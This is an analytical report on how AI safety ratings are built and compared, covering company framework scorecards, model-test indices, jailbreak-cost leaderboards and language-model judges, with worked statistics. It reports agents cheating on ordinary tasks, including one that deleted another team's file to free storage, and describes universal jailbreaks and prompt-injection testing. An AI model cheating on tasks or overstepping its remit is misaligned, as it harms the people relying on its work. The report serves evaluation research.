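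Checklists for company policies go back at least to 2023, when the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge hosted a project in which 15 researchers scored AI companies on 42 policies from *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, a British government document. Their spreadsheet was open, so readers could enter their own marks and see how the totals changed. No company met more than 82% of the practices. Two years later, SaferAI's top score was 34%. The 2023 list contained practices that were then emerging in the AI industry, while SaferAI holds companies to the standards of older, more dangerous industries, so the lower score doesn't mean that companies had become much worse.

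### Two ratings published on the same day

On 17 July 2025, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both released new ratings, and TIME reported the results side by side. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025) covered seven companies and 34 indicators, and an expert panel gave the grades. Five companies appeared in both ratings:

| Company | SaferAI score | SaferAI rank | Future of Life Institute grade | Future of Life Institute rank |
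|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 1 | C+ | 1 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2 | C | 2 |
| Meta | 22% | 3 | D | 5 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 4 | C- | 3 |
| xAI | 18% | 5 | D | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two orders are. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of companies and d is the difference between a company's two ranks. The ranks differ by two for Meta and by one each for Google DeepMind and xAI, so Σd² is 6. With five companies, ρ is 1 − 36/120, or 0.7.

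Five companies are too few to establish the fairly strong agreement this suggests. They can be ranked in 120 ways, and 14 of these would match SaferAI's order at least as well as the observed ranking does, so a random ranking would do so about one time in nine.

The correlation also changes a lot with small decisions. Treating the two Ds as a tie raises it to 0.82. Leaving out Meta makes the two orders identical and raises it to 1. Leaving out Anthropic and OpenAI, on which the raters agree, lowers it to −0.5.

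The choice of companies also affects the correlation. The Future of Life Institute gave Zhipu AI and DeepSeek failing grades, but SaferAI did not rank them because they had not published frameworks. If SaferAI had given both zero, the correlation would have been about 0.88.

The two ratings are also not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute's table of SaferAI's marks suggests that its panel had them as evidence. Some of the agreement may come from the panel reading SaferAI's work, so the agreement is weaker support for either rating.

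### Scope, measurement and weight

Researchers who study why investor ratings of companies differ divide the disagreement into three parts. Raters may look at different things (scope), judge the same thing differently (measurement), or give it a different weight in the total (weight). In July 2025, nearly all the disagreement was about Meta, so the comparison that needs explaining is between Meta and Google DeepMind.

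Differences in scope probably explain much of the disagreement. SaferAI assessed only the frameworks, while the Future of Life Institute's panel also considered present harms, governance and what companies share with the public. Stelling and colleagues give this explanation and cite a third rating that fits it. AI Lab Watch, which also looks at much more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

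SaferAI's own history supports the same conclusion. Its first ratings, in October 2024, drew on all public documents, including research papers and reports on individual models. TIME's article on them, *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, listed Google DeepMind as "weak" and Meta as "very weak". According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), Google DeepMind's score was then twice Meta's. Meta moved ahead in the next round, after SaferAI had narrowed its scope to frameworks. The narrower scope may explain the change, but SaferAI also made its method more detailed and companies rewrote their policies between the two rounds.

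Scope can't fully explain the disagreement, though. The safety frameworks domain in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index uses the same names for its four indicators as SaferAI uses for its four dimensions, yet the institute's panel still rated Google DeepMind (C) above Meta (C-) in that domain. Both companies had updated their frameworks by then, so part of the disagreement may come from the ratings' different dates. The rest would be a difference in measurement, with the panel and SaferAI's researchers valuing similar promises differently.

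Such differences probably arise partly from how much scorers penalize vague language. Stelling and colleagues say that Google DeepMind ranks below Meta partly because its framework relies on discretionary phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Yet the scorers gave Google DeepMind 75%, the highest mark of the twelve companies, on a criterion about monitoring whether safeguards keep working, because the sentence containing that phrase links updates to monitoring after release. Both readings are reasonable, and another team could easily have given 25% on that criterion.

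The effect of the weights is easier to calculate. In July 2025 Meta scored 69% for risk modelling and Google DeepMind 25%. Risk modelling makes up a tenth of SaferAI's total, so this gap gave Meta a 4.4-point advantage, more than its overall lead of two points. If risk modelling had counted for less than about 6%, with the other weights scaled up to match, Google DeepMind would have come third. A company that thinks detailed threat scenarios belong in internal documents could fairly object to this weight, and a regulator who wants to check the reasoning might want to raise it.

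The same calculation is impossible for the Future of Life Institute's grades because its reviewers apply their own weights and do not report them. The share of the disagreement that comes from each cause is therefore unknown.

### Google DeepMind's objection

Google DeepMind told TIME that its approach to safety "extends well beyond what's captured" in the two reports. Siméon Campos, the founder of SaferAI, accepted that the company does some good safety research, but said it scored low because its policies contain few solid commitments.

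The objection accurately describes SaferAI's rating, but Stelling and colleagues have reasons for leaving out research papers and the reports that accompany models. A framework is a standing commitment, whereas a research paper may describe something a company tried once. In 2022, for example, Anthropic published an account of open-ended testing for unknown dangers, but its framework does not mention the practice, so an outsider can't tell whether it continued. Large companies also publish more than small ones, so a rating that counted everything could reward companies for how much they publish.

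Google DeepMind's good research shows that its 20% is a poor summary of the company's work on safety, but not that the rating is wrong. SaferAI has sometimes invited people to read the score as such a summary. beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?* reprints a description in which SaferAI says it rates "risk management practices", which is broader than written commitments. Campos also blurred the line between commitments and conduct when he criticized Google for releasing its model Gemini 2.5 without safety information. That is a serious complaint, but it concerns the company's conduct rather than the promises in its framework.

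### Why disclosure is not the same as safety

Most checklists reward a company for writing something down. Safe companies probably do tend to have more to show, but a company can also raise its score without becoming safer. When developers disclosed more to Stanford in 2024, their transparency scores rose, and they didn't need to change how they built or tested their models. On an index of disclosure, a company earns the same point for publishing an alarming test result as for publishing a reassuring one. IBM's score of 95 in the 2025 edition of Stanford's index shows that IBM is unusually open, but it doesn't show that IBM's models are the safest.

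The opposite mistake is to treat a lack of published safety results as proof that a company did no testing. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. According to *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, an article in China Economic Review (2026), the firm could match published safety results to only 31, and only nine of those had results available by launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813. The companies may have tested many of these models privately. A rater would be right to give the companies low marks for transparency, and a buyer has good reason to be wary of a model without published tests, but the figures don't show how many of the models are dangerous.

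Promises are also hard to score because a company can break them. xAI's draft framework set specific limits on dangerous capabilities, which the final version of August 2025 dropped. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4's scores on tests of hacking ability exceeded the draft's limits. A scorer who read only the draft would have given xAI credit for a firm limit that its own model had already exceeded.

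Rewarding firm language can also penalize candour. When Anthropic loosened some of its commitments in 2026, the research organization GovAI argued in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it is better "to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that won't be followed". A checklist that gives more marks for "we will" than for "we may" would score a promise that won't be kept above an honest statement of constraints. GovAI also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, so raters have good reason to track such retreats. A rater could address both concerns by giving separate marks for the promise and for the company's record of keeping it.

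A ranking of documents also leaves out companies that have none. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published policies, although sixteen agreed in May 2024 to publish them and four more joined later. Cohere is last in SaferAI's table with 8%, while Mistral, which agreed to publish a framework but has not, does not appear. A casual reader could conclude that Cohere is the worst of the group, even though Cohere, unlike Mistral, has published a framework.

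Disclosure is worth rewarding in itself, because outsiders can't check a safeguard they don't know about. Stelling and colleagues chose criteria that they believe companies should document publicly, so they consider a thin safety framework a failing even if the company's private practice is good. They also suggest that closing the gap between typical and leading frameworks could make AI substantially safer. They acknowledge that this assumes better frameworks are associated with lower risk, which they don't test.

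The law may narrow the gap between what companies promise and what they do. Under California's SB-53, a large developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to make vague ones, since a commitment qualified by "as appropriate" is hard to violate. SaferAI gives lower marks for such discretionary language, so companies that care about their score also have a reason to be specific.

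## Composite scores built from model tests

A rater who doesn't trust company documents can test the models instead. The score then depends on what a model does when someone asks it for help with a weapon or leaves it to finish a task unsupervised. But the rater has to choose which behaviours to test and how to turn thousands of answers into one number. In 2026 several publishers made these choices so differently that a model near the top of one list could rank much lower on another.

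### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

The index that Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December 2026 covers 56 models. It combines the firm's own versions of four public tests (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench) with a new one, AA-Safety-Adversarial, which checks whether a model keeps refusing when the user tries common tricks. For each type of harm, the model gets harmful requests, which it should refuse, and harmless ones, which it should answer. The firm then takes a "refusal-weighted mean" of the two success rates. In its simplest form, this is:

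score = w × refusal rate + (1 − w) × compliance rate

Here the refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, the compliance rate is the share of harmless requests that it answers, and w is more than one half.

The exact value of the refusal weight, w, can change which model ranks first, as the original FORTRESS results show. Scale AI published them in 2025, giving each model a risk score and an over-refusal score out of 100, with lower scores better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.1 for risk and 21.8 for over-refusal, while OpenAI's o1 scored 21.7 and 5.2. Subtracting these from 100 gives rough refusal and compliance rates of 85.9 and 78.2 for Claude, and 78.3 and 94.8 for o1. If w is 0.6, o1 leads by 84.9 to 82.8, but if w is 0.75, Claude leads by 84.0 to 82.4. Both values favour refusal, so readers can't tell from the label "refusal-weighted" which model would come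 first.

A high w also gives useless models high scores. With w at 0.75, a model that refused every request would score 75, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, which hardly ever refused a harmless request but had a risk score of 66.3, would score about 50. The useless model doesn't rank first under the weighted mean, but a harmonic mean like HiveTrace's would give it zero.

Artificial Analysis gives enough detail for such checks on its older index of model capability. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the number of questions, number of repeats, marking method and weight for each of nine evaluations. To recompute the Safety Index, a reader would need the same information for its five evaluations, and the value of w.

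Test conditions also affect the comparison. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services. It runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own machines without a separate safety filter. This is meant to simulate what a motivated attacker could do, and it is a sensible approach because someone who downloads a model can leave the filter out. However, if a hospital runs an open-weight model behind a good filter, its patients use a different system from the one that was tested.

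### What the index leaves out

The Safety Index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. These harms come from a list of risks that Artificial Analysis drew up with NVIDIA and Microsoft, with support from 24 other organizations, including Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, MITRE, Scale AI and Gray Swan. The index leaves three of the list's five areas (data protection, interaction between people and AI, and bias) entirely for future versions. It currently covers hacking and harmful content such as self-harm, child abuse and weapons of mass destruction.

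The firm says it left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy because it depends so much on context. This is a reasonable starting point, and it also avoids awkward questions about the self-interest of the partners, several of which build models or sell security products. Few people would suspect NVIDIA of self-interest for wanting models to refuse help with nerve gas, but its influence over a future test of data protection would deserve closer scrutiny.

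Leaving a domain out of a composite can change its scores a lot. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) found average scores of 95.7% for misinformation and 24.3% for privacy and impersonation. That 71-point gap is about twice the 34-point gap between the best and worst models. Leaving out privacy and impersonation would have raised nearly every model's composite score.

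The index also doesn't test how agents behave when given harmless tasks. An agent that refuses every request for a weapon can still delete a colleague's files to finish a job. This omission is a little odd, because the launch article begins with recent incidents in which models caused harmful side effects while pursuing goals people gave them.

### How often agents cheat

Gray Swan measures this kind of misconduct directly. Its Frontier Hazard Tracker, released on the same day as the Safety Index, has 17 benchmarks and no overall score. One benchmark gives agents ordinary tasks and records the share of runs in which they cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

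GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The gap between the lowest and highest rates is large enough to leave little doubt that some models cheat more often than others.

The order near the top is less certain. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, which almost reaches both Astra's rate and that of the best Gemini 4 model. The same average can also result from very different behaviour. An agent that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, as would an agent that cheated in one of every 25 runs of each scenario. The first agent would be easy to use safely if its owner knew which task to keep it away from. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment,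 so a buyer can check whether an agent's cheating is concentrated in a few of them.

Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, under a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It is working with NVIDIA on 12 more benchmarks, while the tracker rates NVIDIA's Nemotron models. This could create a conflict of interest, but Nemotron's poor results so far don't suggest favouritism.

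### What a jailbreak costs

In July 2026, FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, tested four models to find out how much an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal jailbreak", one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that $58 was enough to find one that worked on Grok 4.5 in every domain tested, and $24 was enough for hacking alone. Finding a universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The testers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimate that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

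A price is easier to understand than a score of 79/100, and it has a real unit, so adding another model to the comparison doesn't change it. But the $14,000 is a lower limit, so readers can't tell which of the two strongest models is harder to break. The result also depends on the threshold of three quarters, which excludes an attack that works on 70% of the requests. The cost depends on the attacker too. FAR.AI assumed one with little expertise using its own toolkit, and found that for some models an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

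The nonprofit published a minimum standard alongside the leaderboard. It lists attacks that every leading model should withstand because other developers already defend against them. The standard may be more useful than a ranking to a government buying AI systems, because every model can fail it, whereas a ranking always puts some model first, even if all of them are unsafe.

### How the safest model changes with the question

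These results, all from the second half of 2026, give different answers about which model is safest:

| Question | Publisher | Strong result | Weak result |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does the agent cheat on a task? | Gray Swan | GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8% of runs | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8% |
| How often do attacks succeed in a public contest? | Gray Swan | GPT-6.1 Terra, 0.3% of attempts | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 11.4% |
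| What does a universal jailbreak cost? | FAR.AI | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, over $14,000 | Grok 4.5, $58 |

Part of the variation comes from the choice of models, since the contest covered 24 and FAR.AI only four, all of which now have successors. But rankings can also differ between tests within a single tracker. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest on Gray Swan's test of prompt injection, although they cheated more often than the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. An average of the two results would not serve companies with different needs well, because one whose agent reads email from strangers should probably care more about prompt injection, while one that leaves an agent to write code overnight should care more about cheating.

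Even for one type of harm, the order of magnitude depends on how the publisher phrases the question. Gray Swan reports the chance that a safeguard against chemical weapons fails in one attempt, which is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If p is that chance and every attempt is independent, the chance of at least one failure in n attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For twenty attempts, this gives about 25% for Astra and 69% for Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from their failures and a model that resists one version of a request may resist the next for the same reason. Still, Astra could fairly be described both as "98.6% secure" and as failing against one in four attackers who try twenty times.

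### The EuroSafeAI certificate

EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* covers politics and rights. It describes four equally weighted dimensions: respect for human rights principles, support for democracy, historical accuracy and avoidance of socially harmful actions. In its table, last updated in the first quarter of 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranks first of 17 models, with 81 points and the only A, and Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent ranks last, with 60 points and a C.

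However, the published table has three sub-scores for each model, not four. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has 74, 100 and 68. Their unweighted average is 80.7, which rounds to its total of 81. The same calculation gives the published total for all 17 models. Either the fourth dimension doesn't count towards the total, or the table combines two dimensions into one sub-score, with no note explaining this.

Adding a missing dimension could change the results. With a fourth sub-score of 70, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would average 78 and drop to a B. Claude Opus 4.6, in second place, would overtake it if its fourth sub-score were more than five points higher than Sonnet's. The thirteenth-place model would pass the third-place model if it scored 18 points higher on the fourth dimension, and differences of that size are common in two of the three existing columns.

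Equal weights don't give the three columns equal influence. Paruolo and colleagues measure a column's influence by its squared correlation with the total, which is 0.66 for the first column, 0.78 for the second and about 0.18 for the third. All 17 models score between 62 and 71 in the third column, so it does little to separate them. The top five models all score 100 in the second column, so most of its influence comes from a few low scores at the bottom.

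Scores in the table also depend heavily on how a model is set up. Grok 4.20 scores 96 in the second column, but its multi-agent version scores 68, and that 28-point gap accounts for nearly all of the difference between a B and a C. A quoted score for Grok is therefore ambiguous unless it names the version.

EuroSafeAI calls its data preliminary and its scores indicative, and expects to revise them. It also cites peer-reviewed papers for its methods, so the page may be unfinished rather than careless. But its use of the word "certificate", together with its claim that the criteria conform with the EU AI Act, is a problem because buyers normally take a certificate to mean that someone has finished checking.

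### Grades relative to a reference system

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, avoids false precision by publishing five grades, from Poor to Excellent. Its first version compares how often a system gives unacceptable answers with how often a reference system does. The reference comes from open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The grades work as follows:

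| Grade | Rate of unacceptable answers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | below 0.1% |
| Very Good | less than half the reference rate |
| Good | between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | between 1.5 and 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | more than 3 times the reference rate |

Suppose the reference system gives unacceptable answers to 4% of the prompts. A system with a rate of 3% is graded Good. If MLCommons later adopts a better reference, with a rate of 1.5%, the same system has twice the reference rate and drops to Fair, although it hasn't changed. These grades are still much more stable than scores from min-max normalisation, which any new competitor can move, because the reference changes only when MLCommons changes it. But Excellent is the only grade with an absolute standard. Good means only that a system is about as safe as a particular group of small models was at a particular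 time.

The grades are also wide. With a reference rate of 4%, systems with rates of 2.1% and 5.9% are both Good, although the second gives nearly three times as many bad answers. Wide grades make sense when the measurements are noisy, and MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* warns of "substantial uncertainty" from the choice of prompts, mistakes by the models that mark the answers, and variation when a system answers the same prompt again. It also says that the benchmark uses artificial single prompts, so it can't detect a system that behaves well at first but gives bad answers later in a long conversation.

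### Released answers and saturated tests

In 2024, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues created *HELM Safety* because developers were choosing their own safety tests. They ran five existing benchmarks on 24 models. According to their table, developers or benchmark creators had already published full results for only 17 of the 120 pairings of model and benchmark, and none for GPT-4o, then one of the best-known models.

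The five benchmarks differ enormously in size:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Items |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | social bias | 58,492 |
| Anthropic Red Team | attempts to draw out harmful behaviour | 38,961 |
| XSTest | safe and unsafe requests that look alike | 450 |
| HarmBench | resistance to jailbreaks | 321 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | plainly harmful requests | 100 |

If a rater pooled all the items, BBQ would make up 59% of the total and SimpleSafetyTests 0.1%. Giving each benchmark a fifth of the weight solves that problem but creates another, because the smallest benchmark now supplies most of the uncertainty. Suppose that a model fails 5% of the items on each. The standard error of a failure rate is:

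standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the failure rate and n is the number of items. The standard error is 2.2 percentage points for SimpleSafetyTests and 0.1 for BBQ. The equally weighted average of all five tests has a standard error of 0.54 points, and SimpleSafetyTests accounts for about 65% of its variance. The composite therefore has a margin of error of about one point either way despite including more than 98,000 items, mostly because SimpleSafetyTests has only 100. The true margin is probably larger, since many BBQ questions come from the same templates and aren't independent.

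HELM Safety's great advantage for auditors is that Stanford releases the individual answers. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* uses 36,450 of them, from 81 models on 450 items, to fit a Rasch model, a standard tool from educational testing. It gives each AI model an ability θ and each item a difficulty z, and predicts the chance of a correct answer:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

The researchers fitted this to 80% of the answers and tested it on the rest. Given a randomly chosen correct answer and a randomly chosen incorrect one, it assigned the higher probability to the correct one about 90% of the time.

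XSTest combines two opposite skills, which weakens this apparent case for a single score. Some items are harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, and others are dangerous. A cautious model loses points by refusing the harmless requests and a permissive one by answering the dangerous ones, so both can end up with the same θ. The formula can still predict well, because some items are easy for nearly every model and others are hard. Readers need the individual answers, not just the total, to separate the two kinds of item and see how each model fails.

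Stanford AIMS Lab also marks XSTest as saturated, which means that the leading models score too close to the maximum for the test to be much use in comparing them. The problem a test measures can remain after the test is saturated. A model that fails on 3% of plainly harmful requests still has about a 5% chance of a perfect score on a test of 100, and 3% would be a great many failures at the scale of a popular chatbot. In a composite, a saturated test hardly affects the ranking, but it makes every leading model look safer.

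Developers can train on released test items, which is why Gray Swan keeps its own private. A rater could release old items as it retires them, so that outsiders can check past scores without spoiling the current test.

### Whether a safety test measures safety

A model can also improve on a safety test just by becoming more capable. In their 2024 paper "Safetywashing", Ren and colleagues used that term for presenting such gains as progress on safety. They ran many models on ordinary capability tests and used principal component analysis to reduce each model's results to one capability score. Then they calculated how closely results on each safety benchmark followed that score. Scores on tests of truthfulness and moral knowledge rose closely with capability. Measures of bias and resistance to jailbreaks followed it less closely, and more capable models scored worse on tests of dangerous knowledge.

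The correlation undermines the claim that a higher score is due to safety work, since the developer might have got the same improvement by training a larger model. It doesn't prove that a benchmark is worthless. A better model may recognize dangerous requests more often, which would make it safer. The developers with the strongest models may also have the largest safety teams.

Recent results suggest that scores for safeguards and conduct depend on much more than capability. The four models that FAR.AI tested were all leading models of their time, yet the cost of breaking them differed more than a hundredfold. In EuroSafeAI's table, Gemini 3 Flash scores 67, below the older Gemini 2.5 Flash at 73, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scores three points below DeepSeek V3.2. OpenAI's scores rise instead, from 71 for GPT-5.3 Chat to 76 for GPT-5.5. These scores are preliminary and cover only a few models, but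 a test that measured only capability would be unlikely to produce them. Artificial Analysis plots its Safety Index against its capability index, and every other publisher of a safety score could do the same.

The boundary between safety and capability depends partly on how each is defined. Factual accuracy makes up a third of Superagent's safety score. Artificial Analysis's methodology says that a model's tendency to guess when it doesn't know an answer makes up 5% of its intelligence score. The same index gives a model no credit for an office task if it breaks a rule while doing it. A developer that taught its model to admit ignorance could therefore report a gain in safety on Superagent's index and a gain in intelligence on Artificial Analysis's.

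Bean and colleagues found that such problems of definition are common in AI testing. In their 2025 review, which Ulurmak and Kurban cite, 29 experts found that few articles on benchmarks reported uncertainty. Bean and colleagues ask benchmark builders to define what they want to measure, keep other abilities from affecting the result, choose representative tasks, study models' errors, and argue explicitly that the test measures what it is named for. Keeping other abilities from affecting the result is particularly hard for a safety benchmark, because a model too weak to understand a dangerous request will give a useless answer, which a careless marker may count as safe.

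## Scores assigned by language models

Model tests can produce thousands of answers, so many publishers have a language model mark them. Other raters give a model a document and ask it for a grade, or simply ask it for a number. All three practices can end in the same "72/100", but they leave very different records:

| Practice | What the model receives | What an outsider can check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
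| Grading test answers | a prompt, an answer and a rubric | each answer and verdict, if the publisher releases them |
| Rating a document or company | a file of evidence and a rubric | the evidence, the reasons and the passages cited for each mark |
| Asking for a number | a question | at most the question, the model's version and the reply |

When a language model grades answers, it makes thousands of small judgements, and a person can re-mark a sample to estimate how often it is wrong. A company rating rests on far fewer judgements, so one misreading matters more, and the reader also has to check whether the cited passages support the marks. If only a number is published, an outsider has nothing to re-mark. Asking the model to score again shows only whether its scores are consistent.

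### Agreement with people

Researchers usually evaluate an LLM judge by measuring how often it agrees with human verdicts. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks. They argue that simple agreement systematically overstates how well judges tell good answers from bad ones, because it doesn't correct for chance. For example, if 95% of a model's answers are safe, a judge that calls everything safe will agree with a careful human 95% of the time but never catch an unsafe answer.

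Cohen's kappa makes the correction:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two raters would agree if each assigned its verdicts at random, in the same proportions it actually used. For the judge that calls everything safe, actual agreement and chance agreement are both 95%, so kappa is 0.

The judge in *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* does much better. It agreed with a human reviewer on 93% of 226 answers. About a third of those answers were unsafe, so chance agreement was only about 54%, and kappa was 0.85.

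However, the study had dropped 24 of its 250 prompts because a second AI system found that the judge applied the policy inconsistently to the answers. One of these prompts asked for the exact text of *War and Peace*, which is long out of copyright, under a policy against reproducing copyrighted material. Dropping such prompts is reasonable, but they were probably among the hardest to judge. The 93% therefore covers only prompts on which the judge had passed a consistency check.

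### What changes a verdict

Many evaluators set a judge model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choices, to zero and expect the same verdict every time. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) finds that controlling the temperature isn't enough to make safety verdicts reproducible. One known cause is that commercial services process many users' requests together, and the grouping can slightly alter the calculations. This matters most when a pass or fail decides whether a company deploys a system, since a borderline system could fail on one run and pass on the next.

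The wording of a model's output can also affect its score. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that small changes, such as in the style of the output, could shift a common safety judge's error rate by up to 0.24. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 judges and found that apologetic language alone could skew their preferences by up to 98%. A model that apologizes before giving a harmful answer could therefore look safer than one that doesn't apologize. Larger judges weren't consistently more robust, and combining several judges into a jury reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

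A language model that compares two answers may also favour one because of its position, its length or because the model wrote it. A rater can correct for position by running each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time. To avoid a model's preference for its own output, the rater needs a judge from another developer, or several judges in rotation. Judges that score from 0 to 100 often favour round numbers, so in practice they may use only about ten of the 101 values. A short scale with a definition for each level loses little information and is easier to check.

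Jailbreaks are particularly hard to judge because they distort the answers as well as the prompts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* checked judges against 6,642 human-verified labels and found that performance often fell to nearly the level of chance. Models write in different styles, attacks change those styles, and some kinds of harm are more ambiguous than others. Standard judges also greatly overestimated how often attacks succeeded. The 93% agreement above came from answers to fairly direct questions, so a judge that works on those needs a separate check before anyone uses it on jailbreaks.

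### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

If a rater knows how often a judge makes mistakes, simple algebra can remove their average effect. The judge's sensitivity is the share of unsafe answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of safe answers that it passes. The observed rate combines correct flags with false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

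Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 10% of a model's answers as unsafe. The corrected rate is (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 5.9%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 59 are unsafe and 941 are safe. The judge flags 53 of the unsafe answers and 47 of the safe ones, so nearly half of its flags are wrong. When unsafe answers are rare, even a small error rate on safe answers can make the measured unsafe rate much too high.

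The formula also works on published results. The judge in *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* had a sensitivity of 0.91. The study's figures imply that it also wrongly flagged about nine of the 146 answers that the human reviewer considered safe, so its specificity was about 0.94. This gives these corrections:

| Domain | Judged unsafe | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and impersonation | 75.7% | 81.7% |
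| Misinformation | 4.3% | −2.2% |
| Average of all ten domains | 26.8% | 24.3% |

A negative rate is impossible, so the judge must have been more accurate on misinformation than these figures suggest. It may do better in that domain than in others, or the estimate of its specificity may be wrong. That estimate is based on only nine false alarms, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 11%. The 4.3% figure is too close to the judge's own error rate to show how much misinformation the models produced, or whether they produced any.

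Applying the same correction to every model can't change their order, because it only shifts and stretches the scale. The order can be wrong when the judge's error rates differ between models. Suppose two models both give unsafe answers 20% of the time, but the second model's style lowers the judge's sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.66, a drop as large as the biggest shift that Eiras and colleagues found. With a specificity of 0.95, the judge's scores would be 22% for the first model and 17.2% for the second. Correcting both with a sensitivity of 0.90 gives 20% and 14.4%, so two equally unsafe models end up almost six points apart. To prevent this, a rater needs human labels for each model. A sample of 226 answers from 20 models has about 11 per model, which is far too few.

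### Validating a score without labelled answers

Some raters have no human labels. For instance, a Norwegian public agency that wants to compare chatbots may find no safety benchmark in Norwegian. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) propose a way to validate a score in this situation and try it on SimpleAudit, their open-source tool.

SimpleAudit uses three models. An auditor plays the user and probes the target, which is the model under test, and a judge then reads the conversation and gives it a severity from 0 (a critical failure) to 4. The score is the average severity, rescaled to 100:

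score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / (4N)

Here N is the number of scenarios and each s is a severity. The tool reports the share of critical failures separately, since a good average can hide them.

To replace the missing labels, Gautam and colleagues compare models whose relative safety they already know. They take ordinary models and "abliterated" versions, which someone has altered to remove their tendency to refuse. The two versions have about the same abilities, so a valid safety score should put the ordinary one higher. The score has to pass three checks:

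- It separates the ordinary models from the altered ones.
- It depends more on the target than on the auditor or the judge.
- It stays about the same when the test is repeated.

SimpleAudit separated the two groups well, as measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen run of the ordinary model scores higher than a randomly chosen run of the altered one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across 12 combinations of target, auditor and judge, with ten runs of each version, AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 1.00. This is a necessary test but an easy one, because removing a model's refusals is a drastic change. A tool that passes it may still fail to detect smaller differences. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison also doesn't cover harms that don't involve refusal.

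The target also mattered most. Its partial η², the share of variation linked to one factor after setting aside the others, was 0.52, against 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. (These shares don't have to sum to one.) The choice of auditor and judge therefore affects scores a lot, and Gautam and colleagues accept only comparisons made with the same auditor, judge and settings. If a judge is equally strict with two targets, its strictness cancels out when they are compared, but the auditor's influence doesn't cancel in the same way. Using GPT-5 as the auditor lowered all the ordinary models' scores into a narrow band, which nearly erased the differences between them.

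Gautam and colleagues conclude that averaging ten runs brings scores to within about a point, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. For ordinary models, a single run was typically 8.3 points away from a scenario's ten-run average, while the average of nine runs was only 0.9 points away. But the nine runs came from the same ten, and leaving one run out always moves the average by one ninth of that run's distance from it. The gap would therefore shrink ninefold however noisy the tool was. A fairer estimate of the typical error in a ten-run average is 8.3 divided by the square root of 9, or about 2.8 points per scenario. The average over a whole set of scenarios would be more precise.

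The smallest judge gave a rating of low or pass to 44% of the conversations that GPT-5 rated critical or high in severity. The two larger local judges did so about 10% of the time, while GPT-5's own ratings differed from each other this much in 4% of cases. Gautam and colleagues used GPT-5 as the standard and left comparison with human judgement for future work, so these figures measure agreement with a stronger model, not necessarily accuracy.

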